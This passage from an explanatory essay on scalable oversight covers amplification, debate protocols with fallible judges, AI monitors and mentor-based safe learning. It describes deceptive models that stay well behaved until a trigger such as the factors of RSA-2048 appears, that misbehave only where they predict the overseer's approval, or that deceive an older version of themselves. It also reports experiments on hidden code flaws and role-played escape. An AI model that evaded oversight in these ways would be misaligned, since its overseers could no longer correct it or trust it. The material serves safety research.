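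Christiano also raised the objection that the learner may find an argument that the overseer does not, even if the overseer is more intelligent. Suppose the learner has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of thinking of a particular way to deceive the overseer. Over a million episodes, it has a 63% chance of thinking of it at least once. An overseer who is ten times as likely to think of the same trick in any one episode still has only a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so in the episode when the learner does. The overseer therefore needs access to the learner's reasoning, or some other way to know where to look.

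In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders suggested making up for rare detection with heavier penalties. If the overseer detects a forbidden action with probability p, and the action gives the learner a reward of g, a penalty larger than g/p makes the action's expected reward negative. If p is one in a million and g is 1, the penalty has to exceed a million.

False alarms are a serious problem for this scheme. If the overseer also flags one safe action in a million, the same penalty outweighs the reward for safe actions. The learner must also be able to anticipate the penalty, since it would rarely experience one. If the overseer has a blind spot and never detects an unsafe action, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

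### What each round costs

Dividing a question into parts creates more opportunities for error. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, gives a combined failure rate of 9.6% for ten calls that each fail 1% of the time. If each of the ten calls depends on ten more, there are 100 chances to fail and the rate is 63%. A third level raises it to 99.996%.

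Christiano's answer was to alternate amplification with reliability amplification, the voting scheme for unreliable agents. Let each round of amplification add Δ′ to the overseer's ability and multiply its failure rate by R′. Let each round of reliability amplification subtract Δ from its ability and divide the failure rate by R. Returning to the original failure rate takes log R′ / log R rounds of reliability amplification, so the overseer gains ability overall only if

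Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The condition is easier to meet if two good agents can always outvote a bad one. Reliability amplification then reduces a failure rate of ε to about 3ε², so it helps proportionally more when failures are rarer. Suppose developers alternate one round of capability amplification, using ten calls per question, with one round of reliability amplification. A failure rate of 0.1% rises to about 1% and then falls to 0.03%, but a rate of 1% rises to 9.6% and falls only to about 2.6%. The initial rate has to be below roughly one in 300 for the cycle to improve reliability. Several rounds of capability amplification might also be needed to recover the ability lost in one vote, which would require a still lower starting rate.

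Reinforcement learning may reduce the need for this repair. Christiano pointed out that if an overseer fails 1% of the time, the average reward changes by only about 0.01, so the learner should still avoid highly undesirable actions. This argument holds if the failures are random, but if the overseer approves the same catastrophe every time, that catastrophe earns the full reward.

### Questions too simple to contain an attack

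Christiano calls an input an *attack* if it causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively. An attack could be a misleading argument that persuades a person to sabotage the group. Showing it to ten copies of the person produces ten saboteurs, so having the copies vote doesn't help. *Security amplification* is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

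The proposal is to break a question into pieces too small to contain an attack. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. If each copy of the agent sees only a single word or a description of how the words relate, the copies might together work out what a sentence containing the phrase means without any of them reading the phrase. Copies can also choose their wording partly at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to get one copy to send the phrase to another.

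To make "small" precise, Christiano imagined a person choosing questions at random from every kind of question they might think of. Half the time, the person picks a random question and then a random subquestion that comes up in answering it. If this process produces question Q with probability μ(Q), the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits.

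Suppose the simplest attack on an individual has a complexity of 25 bits. If the group can break every question of 25 bits or more into pieces below 25 bits, no member sees an attack. Any successful attack on the group then has to be more complex than 25 bits. The developers train a new model on the group's answers, build a new group from copies of that model, and repeat. Christiano hoped that the simplest attack would eventually become too complex for anyone to find.

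The argument requires subquestions to be simpler than the questions they come from. Suppose each question has N subquestions. The random process can reach subquestion Q′ by choosing one of its parent questions, deciding to take a subquestion, and picking Q′ from the N available. This gives

μ(Q′) ≥ (total μ of all the parent questions) / 2N.

With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32, so Q′ is simpler than a particular parent if all its possible parents together are more than 32 times as likely as that one. This means that someone who sees only the subquestion must have less than a one-in-32 chance of guessing which question it came from, so the subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent. "When did this happen?" leaves out a lot, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu.

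Each further bit discarded makes the subquestion one bit simpler. If every subquestion discards 15 bits, each level of division reduces the complexity by ten bits.

Christiano also estimated how thoroughly people could test the simplest questions. One person generating a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. Christiano expected that with some deliberate searching, they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. Testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions therefore seemed feasible. If such a test found no attacks, there would be 95% confidence that attacks make up less than about three in 100 million questions, and the simplest attack would have a complexity of at least 25 bits.

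Christiano was fairly comfortable assuming that a set of 10^8 questions would contain no attack, but not a set of 10^30, which corresponds to about 100 bits. Going from 25 bits to 100 at ten bits per level takes eight levels. If each question has 16 subquestions, answering one question through all eight levels would take more than four billion calls. Distillation avoids this because each new group makes only 16 calls to the latest model. But distillation can introduce new weaknesses, and security amplification removes only those that came from the original human.

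The complexity measure also indicates how much selection pressure the overseer can withstand. Christiano defined the complexity of a distribution of questions as the largest factor by which the distribution raises any question's probability, expressed in bits. That factor is K, which multiplies the miss rate after training. Searching through about 33 million candidates can apply 25 bits of pressure, so a learner trained to win approval could plausibly exceed what ten people had tested in a year.

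### Where the argument is weakest

Christiano didn't think this was the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one. A group can also break a question down badly. If a copy asks "Is the following argument valid?" and attaches the whole argument, the subquestion keeps almost everything in the original question, so the next copy sees the full attack.

An honest mistake doesn't count as an attack, and it can be as simple as a wrong answer to a short, ordinary question such as "Is a 6.8-metre street a main road?" An analyst who follows the 6.5-metre guideline would get this wrong every time, and so would every model trained on those answers. One critic of the scheme argued that reliability amplification would remove errors that a good agent could recognise, but that a hidden error would reappear in thousands of copies and spread through later rounds. Amplification could correct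 the guideline only if some of the copies traced its origin and checked it against a better source.

Some skills can't be divided. Christiano discusses Wei Dai's example of a person who has learned to translate from many examples. The person can't explain everything they have learned and can use it only by translating. If no translator sees a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system might not know the language at all and could only recommend consulting a dictionary.

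Christiano accepted this loss. His "impoverished overseer" would be able to answer only about a billion of the most common questions directly, but he hoped that enough copies of it could still reason their way to any conclusion that mattered and learn to use outside expertise. Whether they could is an open question. The danger for oversight is that the learner may acquire exactly the skills the overseer has given up. For example, a car trained on millions of whole drives could learn traffic patterns that no list of subquestions captures.

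Weighing evidence may be another such skill. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists combining correlated evidence among the research tasks that are hard to supervise. Suppose five test reports all find the car safe, but the tests all used the same faulty map. Even if each copy read one report and assessed it accurately, the group would still be far too confident unless one of them thought to ask about the maps.

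A group can behave badly even if each of its members behaves well. In an exchange published by the research institute MIRI, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether a large number of agents with limited intelligence could produce powerful understanding without, in effect, running an AI program they don't understand. Christiano replied that the argument was not that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". Christiano thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, so the aim is to start with agents free of harmful optimisation and combine them without adding any.

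Christiano admitted that a group could add it by accident. One copy might answer the question "What does the user want?", and another might then work out which behaviour best satisfies that answer. Each step seems harmless, but together they search for extreme ways to satisfy a description of the user's wishes, and that description may be slightly wrong. Another reader pointed out that a group able to carry out any computation could be led to run a harmful program contained in its input. Hackers do something similar when they chain harmless fragments of a program to make it do what they want.

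In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the whole approach was doomed. Wei Dai received one award, and another went to a critique of security amplification. Christiano later concluded that the original method for dividing inputs couldn't work by itself, but still considered the basic approach plausible.

### Judging situations that nobody can construct

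Even an overseer who could answer every question correctly would need an adversary to find the catastrophic situations, and some of these are practically impossible to construct during training. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has published. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees those primes. It could quickly check them by multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour. The model could also wait for a certain date.

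*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post developed at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, explores a way around this. The adversary only has to describe a situation, for instance "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An amplified overseer then examines the model's internals and estimates two probabilities, whose product becomes the penalty in training:

penalty = P(the situation arises in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably in that situation).

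If the overseer thinks the model has a 1% chance of encountering the factors, and a 90% chance of misbehaving if it does, the penalty is 0.009. The adversary looks for the description with the largest penalty. "Unacceptable" is narrower here than "catastrophic", because the post treats an honest mistake as acceptable. The post focuses mainly on models that pursue the wrong goal or deceive their developers.

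Ordinary testing can be enough if the model can't distinguish training from use. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the model behaves well in m training episodes, the chance of at least one failure in the next n episodes is n/(m + n + 1). After ten million good drives, the chance of a failure in the next 100,000 is about 1%. But a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 could complete any number of good drives before then.

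When the amplified overseer estimates a low probability of unacceptable behaviour, the true probability must also be low. The overseer therefore needs to know roughly what situations will arise in use, and what the model would do in situations that nobody can show the model. It must also resist deception, because a model could learn to predict the overseer's verdicts and misbehave only where it predicts approval.

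An overseer who stays uncertain by default can avoid being deceived, because the model then has to prove that it is safe. But this also makes it harder for a good model to pass. According to the post, the most critical condition is that a competitive model exists whose safety the overseer can verify, and that developers can find it without too much difficulty. The overseer needs to know more about the model than the model knows about itself, including what it believes, what it is trying to achieve, and which facts its good behaviour depends on. The post concludes that the approach has little chance of working without tools that reveal this much about a model's internals.

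The oversight may also be circular, because the overseer consists partly of the model it is judging. The post suggests having an older, trusted version do the judging. If developers save every version of the model, the overseer can search backwards for the point where unacceptable behaviour began, and the developers can retrain from just before it. A binary search of 1,000 saved versions takes about ten checks, provided that the bad behaviour doesn't disappear again. The method fails if the model learns to deceive its older version between two checks.

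### Early experiments with amplification

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on algorithmic problems, without giving the learner any external reward. In one task, the system has to work out where an item in a list ends up after many repeats of the same rearrangement. It can find the result of 64 steps by combining the answers to two questions about 32 steps, each of which it can split in the same way. The model learned to solve such problems from answers to the easier ones.

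These tasks suit the method unusually well, because each has an exact answer and a known way to divide it, and the learner had no reason to deceive anyone. Christiano and Amodei described their work at the time as preliminary and said later versions would probably include feedback from real people. Even in the rearrangement task, errors could accumulate quickly. If a system looked up all 64 steps separately, with a 1% chance of error on each, about 47% of its answers would depend on at least one wrong step.

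With funding from Christiano, Richard Möhn set out to measure how an overseer's failures affect this process. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a plan to adapt the 2018 system to reinforcement learning, introduce overseer failures, and see how the overall failure rate changes. Möhn wanted to find out whether amplification always needs a separate step to restore reliability.

Möhn first ran small experiments with the original version, which learns by imitation. The trained model became more reliable than the amplified overseer it learned from, as expected if the overseer's failures were random, because a learner that can't predict the failures does best by giving the usual answer. Distillation might then remove some of the errors that amplification adds. But Möhn said most of the other results either confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of mistakes. Möhn left alignment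 research in 2020 without reporting results for reinforcement learning. It remained unclear whether systematic errors would also shrink or would grow from round to round.

### When the learner is more capable than its overseer

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between overseer and opponent. They had 15 language models compete both as overseers and as opponents trying to evade oversight. They rated each model in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. For general ability, they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better.

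They then calculated what would happen if developers used a trusted model to oversee a somewhat stronger one, which would oversee a still stronger one, and so on. The table shows the chance that every step succeeds when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing models is right | 51.7% |
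| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger models. By comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US standard for nuclear reactors that limits serious core damage to less than one event in 10,000 years of operation.

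Adding intermediate overseers makes each step easier but also adds more chances to fail. It helps only if the task favours the overseer. Suppose ability translates directly into skill at the oversight game, and neither role has an advantage. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time. If the game instead gives the overseer an advantage worth 300 points, the overall success rate is 36% with one step, 41% with two, and 38% with three.

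How well an overseer does against a stronger opponent also depends on the game. In debate, better overseers judged more accurately, and better debaters were no harder to judge. In the programming game, general ability improved the attackers' results more than the overseers'. Stronger attackers were better at writing a hidden flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. The weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. All the models are now far behind the best available. A role-played escape also differs greatly from a real one, and a program that only has to pass automated tests can contain flaws that are obvious to people.

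Greater ability doesn't help if the transcript lacks the necessary information. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied whether AI monitors could tell when an assistant had given one customer another customer's data. In some cases, a leaked value looked exactly like a correct one. For any monitor that reads a single transcript, however intelligent, the average of its accuracy on leaks and on clean transcripts can be at most

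½ + ½ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of transcript are. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never overlap. When TV is 0, the monitor can do no better than a coin toss. Dividing the question among a thousand copies doesn't change that, unless some of them can get information from outside the transcript.

When TV was 1, the leaks were easy to recognise, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak without false alarms, but nine language models averaged only 60.9%. In a separate test, telling the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. This supports part of the case for amplification, since the same models judged better when asked a smaller, more specific question, but someone had to know which question to ask. Xu found no clear relation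 between the models' general ability and their accuracy as monitors, though testing nine models could reveal only a strong relation.

Monitors can sometimes get the missing information by running the assistant again with different data from the other customer. Seven of the models averaged 90.0% when they could compare the two runs using an explicit rule. Models that were only told to imagine the second run scored 50.4%. But monitors that compared only the requested item missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Monitors that looked for any difference flagged 75.7% of clean answers, because an assistant often words the same answer differently.

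Weaker overseers can control a stronger model's average behaviour if they get reliable feedback. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines penalties from several overseers and adjusts the system's caution in response to observed violations. With a target violation rate of 10%, a stronger, adversarial agent broke the rules 9.7% of the time on software tasks and 10.9% of the time in text-based games. The main guarantee assumes that the system learns exactly how much harm was done after every step. The guarantee also limits the violation rate only over the long run, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

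## Can debate work with a judge who is wrong on some unknown questions?

*Debate* also breaks a hard question into small ones, but two AI models do this by arguing, and a person answers only one small question at the end. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Suppose one model, Alice, claims that a drive was safe, and another, Bob, disputes this. Alice supports the claim with smaller claims, Bob attacks one of them, and Alice supports that one in turn. They continue until they disagree about something the analyst can look up, such as the width of a street. The analyst's answer decides who wins, and the winner earns the reward. The hope is that Bob can always find the weak point in a false argument.

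In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a computation of s steps, that is log2 s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. But if the judge is wrong about the step Bob points to, the wrong side wins, and Alice can learn to steer debates towards questions the judge gets wrong.

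### Letting Bob overwrite the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a remedy that assumes the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, picks a set containing at most a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win only with an argument that holds up under every such set of errors.

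This protects against false claims because Bob can pick exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and fill in the right answers. He then wins as if the judge were an oracle. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice can lose while defending a true claim. If the claim is that a drive was safe, the protocol misses fewer unsafe drives but raises more false alarms.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, all equally common, and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. The car drove fast but legally on a road eight metres wide. Alice argues that the road is eight metres wide, that roads of that width are main roads, and that the speed was legal on a main road. Her argument is a single chain of three answers, so Bob needs to overwrite only one of them to win.

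Now suppose Alice has 11 chains that share no questions, and each is enough to prove the claim. One might rely on a speed-limit sign and another on the council's road register. Bob has to break all 11 but can overwrite only ten answers, so Alice wins. With ten chains, she would lose. She would also lose with 11 if they all depended on the analyst's answer about which widths count as residential, because Bob could break them all by overwriting that one answer.

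The judge's errors don't have to be independent. If a faulty map makes the analyst wrong on ten questions, Bob can correct all ten, but if it makes the analyst wrong on 20, the assumption about ε is false and Alice may win with a false claim. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Irving's rule handles correlated errors only if their total stays within ε.

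### Which questions does ε refer to?

A fraction of questions means little until the developers specify how common each question is. Irving considers two distributions: the questions people normally receive and the questions trained debaters end up asking. These can be very different. Questions about streets between 6.5 and 7 metres wide might make up less than 1% of everyday questions but nearly all of those reaching the analyst after training.

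For Bob's overwriting to work despite this shift, the developers have to measure Bob's allowance and the judge's error rate on the same distribution. If they use everyday questions, Bob can correct every error, however often Alice exploits it, but the developers may not know how common each question is. If they use the debaters' questions, they can find the distribution by running the trained models, but the judge's error rate on those questions may be far above ε and may change with further training. Either way, the limit on the judge's errors remains an assumption.

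### A saved copy of Bob

Bob has to commit to a set of questions before the debate, or Bob could simply overwrite whichever answers turned out to matter. But if questions can be 100 binary digits long, a complete list would need 2^100 entries. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, in place of the list:

1. Bob sees the claim under debate, and the developers save a copy of Bob's current state as Cliff.
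2. They ask Cliff about a random sample of questions and check that it rejects no more than a fraction ε of them.
3. Alice and Bob debate. If they reach a question that Cliff rejects, Bob chooses the answer.

The developers reset Cliff before each question, so its decision can't depend on what they asked earlier. The check in step 2 takes millions of questions if ε is one in a million, but no human time.

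The difficulty is that Cliff must work out before the debate which questions to reject in every part of it. Irving considered building up Cliff's choices as the debate goes along, but didn't know how to divide the allowance when different lines of argument can lead to the same question.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use resets to check a single model with no opponent. Their method works when changing a small fraction of the judge's answers can't change the result. A false result then requires many false answers, so a few random checks will probably find one. In their experiment, an image classifier played the judge. The largest computation used about 67 million of the classifier's answers, but checking a result typically took about 76. The classifier's answers counted as correct by definition, so the experiment doesn't show how well the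 method works when the judge makes mistakes. The guarantee also fails if the model can leave itself notes that survive a reset, which would be a problem for Cliff too.

### Objections to the error limit

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε, since many of the questions people would want to ask the judge have no known right answer. Irving replied that where a larger team with more time and expertise gives more accurate answers, developers can compare the judge with that team, provided they also know the distribution. Otherwise, they could raise ε until it starts to hold back useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε that the work can tolerate, but the judge's true error rate could be higher.

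Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that human error is too complex to describe with a single number. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. If the debaters can manipulate the judge, ε depends partly on what they say.

Dai also doubted that Alice could defend many true claims. Suppose the judge is replaced with a *halting oracle*, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer and stay within ε. Alice can then win only by proving the claim without the oracle. Dai asked whether Bob really chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the claim. Bob does in Irving's version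 with Cliff, but Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε.

The car example has the same problem. If there are a million equally common questions instead of 1,000, an ε of 1% lets Bob overwrite 10,000 answers, and Alice needs 10,001 separate chains. Limiting Bob to ten answers again would require an ε of one in 100,000, and the judge would have to be that accurate. Measuring ε on the debaters' own questions would also limit Bob, because the relevant questions would make up more of the total, but the judge may be much less accurate on them. Dai's second objection concerns usefulness more than safety, since overwriting helps only Bob.

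### When neither debater can find the flaw

These arguments assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters with limited computing power, Irving expected the protocol could protect only against sets of errors that have an efficient description, and was not confident about what could be proved.

Even with a perfect judge, limited debaters face another problem, the *obfuscated argument*. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, so they know one of the ten claims must be false. But Bob can't tell which one without factoring the number, and that is far too hard.

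*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one probability, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that part further. Alice earns reward for being right about the direction of Bob's errors, which is checked first against Bob's later estimates and finally against the judge's answer. For the ten ranges, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, and so can't reliably find an estimate that is far off.

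Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each step. This is manageable only if q is small. Alice needs an argument that is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the parts have little effect on the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. The 2025 version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three later co-authors found and corrected the error.

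A single chain of 33 answers has a ρ of 33. If the same answers form 11 separate chains of three, any one of which is enough, ρ is 3. A lone chain of three also has a ρ of 3. The ten extra chains don't help because stability allows all the errors to happen together, so every chain might fail on the same occasions. Extra chains do help under Irving's rule, because it limits how many answers can be wrong in total.

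Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. The guarantee for such arguments holds only on average over questions. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of division, Alice must know how to make stable arguments for all but about one question in a billion to keep her error rate to one in a million.

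Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a guarantee for every individual question. Alice divides her claim into parts and answers each one. Bob wins immediately if the argument's ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters, and the debate continues from there. If Alice's original claim is false, a debate with d levels exposes it with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 290 debates would expose a false claim with 99% probability. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would take 970,299 answers. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do much better than ρ^d.

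Both protocols treat the judge's final answer as the truth. If Alice's false answer lies in the analyst's blind spot, the analyst agrees with it and Alice wins. At best, then, debate gives the same result as an enormous computation in which the analyst answers every small question, including the ones they get wrong. Irving pointed out that systematic bias can make that computation unsafe even without debate training.

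Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that a result is not very meaningful if changing a few error-prone human answers would change it. They suggest making computations more robust by rewording questions or taking the majority answer of several people, though this doesn't remove errors the people share. In the drug example, the full computation still gives the right result if the judge is systematically wrong about a tenth of the studies, but not if the judge is wrong about the only answer that matters in a chain.

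*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for the person's mistakes in its theory. Its guarantees depend on limits on how often, in each round, a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the two limits add up to 15% and errors are independent between rounds, a false claim survives ten rounds about six times in a billion. But if the person misunderstands the check the same way every time, ten rounds may be no better than one.

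### What the safety case assumes about people

The debate-based safety case for an AI research assistant includes nothing like Bob's overwriting. Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out during training, so they need to limit only systematic ones. Because a model that imitates human judges decides the debates, this limit has to cover both the judges' errors about reality and the model's errors in imitating them. The developers would also have to show that the model doesn't deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained.

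Buhl and colleagues propose testing people in trial debates on subjects like mathematics, where the answers are known. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is unclear how low the error rate has to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. They suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

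The assistant's final research paper would have to pass several separate debates, but a judge with a systematic error could accept the same false claim in all of them. For high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people make fewer errors where the consequences are worse. If that is wrong, the errors could still include catastrophic ones even if they are rare overall.

### Experiments with fallible judges

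Experiments so far have mostly measured whether debate makes judges more accurate on average. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read, but the benefit had not carried over to cases where the judge knew as much as they did. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight methods like debate.

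The format of the discussion also matters. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check, which raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests using debate to produce training rewards, with a critic that argues about a stronger model's answer. This is closer to how the hardening loop would use debate, because the judge's errors would affect what the learner does.

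*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares human and AI judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Despite the title, the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance. Human judges improved from 41% to 58%. They also did better on related topics, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

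After the debates, people were still wrong about 42% of the time. They were judging whole scientific questions, so they might do much better on the small questions at the end of a longer debate. But if ε were near 42%, Bob could overwrite almost half of the answers, and very few true claims would survive.

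## Which guarantees need less from the overseer?

An analyst who can't recognise every catastrophe in a transcript may still be able to drive the car safely, because driving requires knowing only one safe action in the situation at hand, while judging transcripts requires knowing everything a learner could do wrong. Several guarantees rely on a person's ability to drive safely. They let the learner consult that person during real drives, which Christiano's model doesn't allow.

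### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues call this person the *mentor*. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids a catastrophe at that step, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of the payoffs. The learner learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees a payoff, because people can observe whether a crash happened but not how likely it was.

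The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps safely minus the learner's own chance. As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps at which the learner asks the mentor should go to zero. A learner that always asked would have no regret, but the mentor would be making every decision.

To stop asking, the learner has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, meaning that if the learner borrows the mentor's action from another situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.1 per metre of street width, borrowing an action from a street ten centimetres narrower adds at most one percentage point of risk.

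The car example violates this assumption if distance means width, because speeding is a catastrophe on a 6.99-metre street and harmless on a 7.01-metre one. The assumption could still hold under a measure of distance that puts residential streets far from main roads even when their widths are similar. The learner needs a way to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, but it doesn't need to know the formula for this measure.

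Local generalisation alone is not enough. Suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, either accelerating or holding back is right, and knowing the answer for one section doesn't help with the others. With L at 1, a wrong action adds at most one in 20,000 to the risk. The car makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. The small risks add up, and the car has at best about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

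Plaut and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, the regret goes to 1 in some cases, even if the learner knows L and every situation in advance.

The way out is to limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. It has to come from a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. For the 1,024 street-width policies, the relevant measure of complexity is ten, the same as the mistake bound. The algorithm then has two parts:

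- It keeps a weight for each policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and asks questions at random times to keep the weights accurate.
- Before it acts, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. If not, it asks.

The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the check limits how much each departure can cost. If n features describe a situation, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

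regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

With one feature and a million decisions, the learner makes about 100,000 queries and departs from the mentor's policy about 100 times. Each departure adds at most about one in 10,000 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most about 1%. With ten features, the learner makes about 720,000 queries and the regret bound is 52%. Cutting that bound to a tenth would take 10^21 times as many decisions.

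Regret compares the learner with the mentor, so a learner isn't penalized for repeating the mentor's errors. If the analyst with the 6.5-metre guideline is the mentor and speeds on 6.8-metre residential streets, a car that does the same incurs no regret. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up an application without one. But the mentor doesn't have to be a good judge. Someone who habitually drives slowly on every small street would be good enough, even if they couldn't say which streets count as residential.

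Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could also earn high reward when some actions are irreversible and the environment never resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies that setting. It uses the same rule of asking for help in unfamiliar states and again compares the learner's safety with the mentor's.

### Learners that avoid anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the measure of distance with pessimism. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner starts out believing they can fall to −L. Once it expects high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a great deal. It hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. Suppose L is 1,000 and the best plan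 would earn the full reward unless it led to permanent disaster. The learner then hands over control if it thinks the chance of disaster is about 0.2% or more.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this learner eventually does about as well as the best of its mentors at almost every step, and that its own planning never causes an event with a simple description before a mentor has caused one. This protects against simple catastrophes that no mentor would cause, and the mentors don't have to recognise them. But once a mentor has sped on a 6.8-metre street, the theorem no longer rules out the learner doing the same. It also doesn't cover catastrophes that take a long description. The learner itself is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

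Liaw and Plaut's learner has no mentor but can abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. If situations come at random from a fixed source, the learner's average regret goes to zero. This is impossible if every situation is far from anything the learner knows, because it then has no safe way to explore. The regret bound also gets exponentially worse as the number of features grows. The approach requires that abstaining always be safe, as staying put is for a parked car, and a car in the fast lane of a motorway has no such option.

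### Delegating to a sane advisor

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies a learner that sees its rewards and has to plan ahead in a world with *traps*, which are states that permanently reduce the reward it can earn. At each step, the learner either acts itself or delegates the decision to an *advisor* and observes what the advisor does.

The assumptions about the advisor became weaker as the theory developed. In an early version, only the advisor could see the reward, and the advisor had to choose the best action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires only that the advisor avoids catastrophic actions and sometimes takes a nearly optimal one. In Kosoy's 2019 paper, an advisor is *ε-sane* if two conditions hold in every state:

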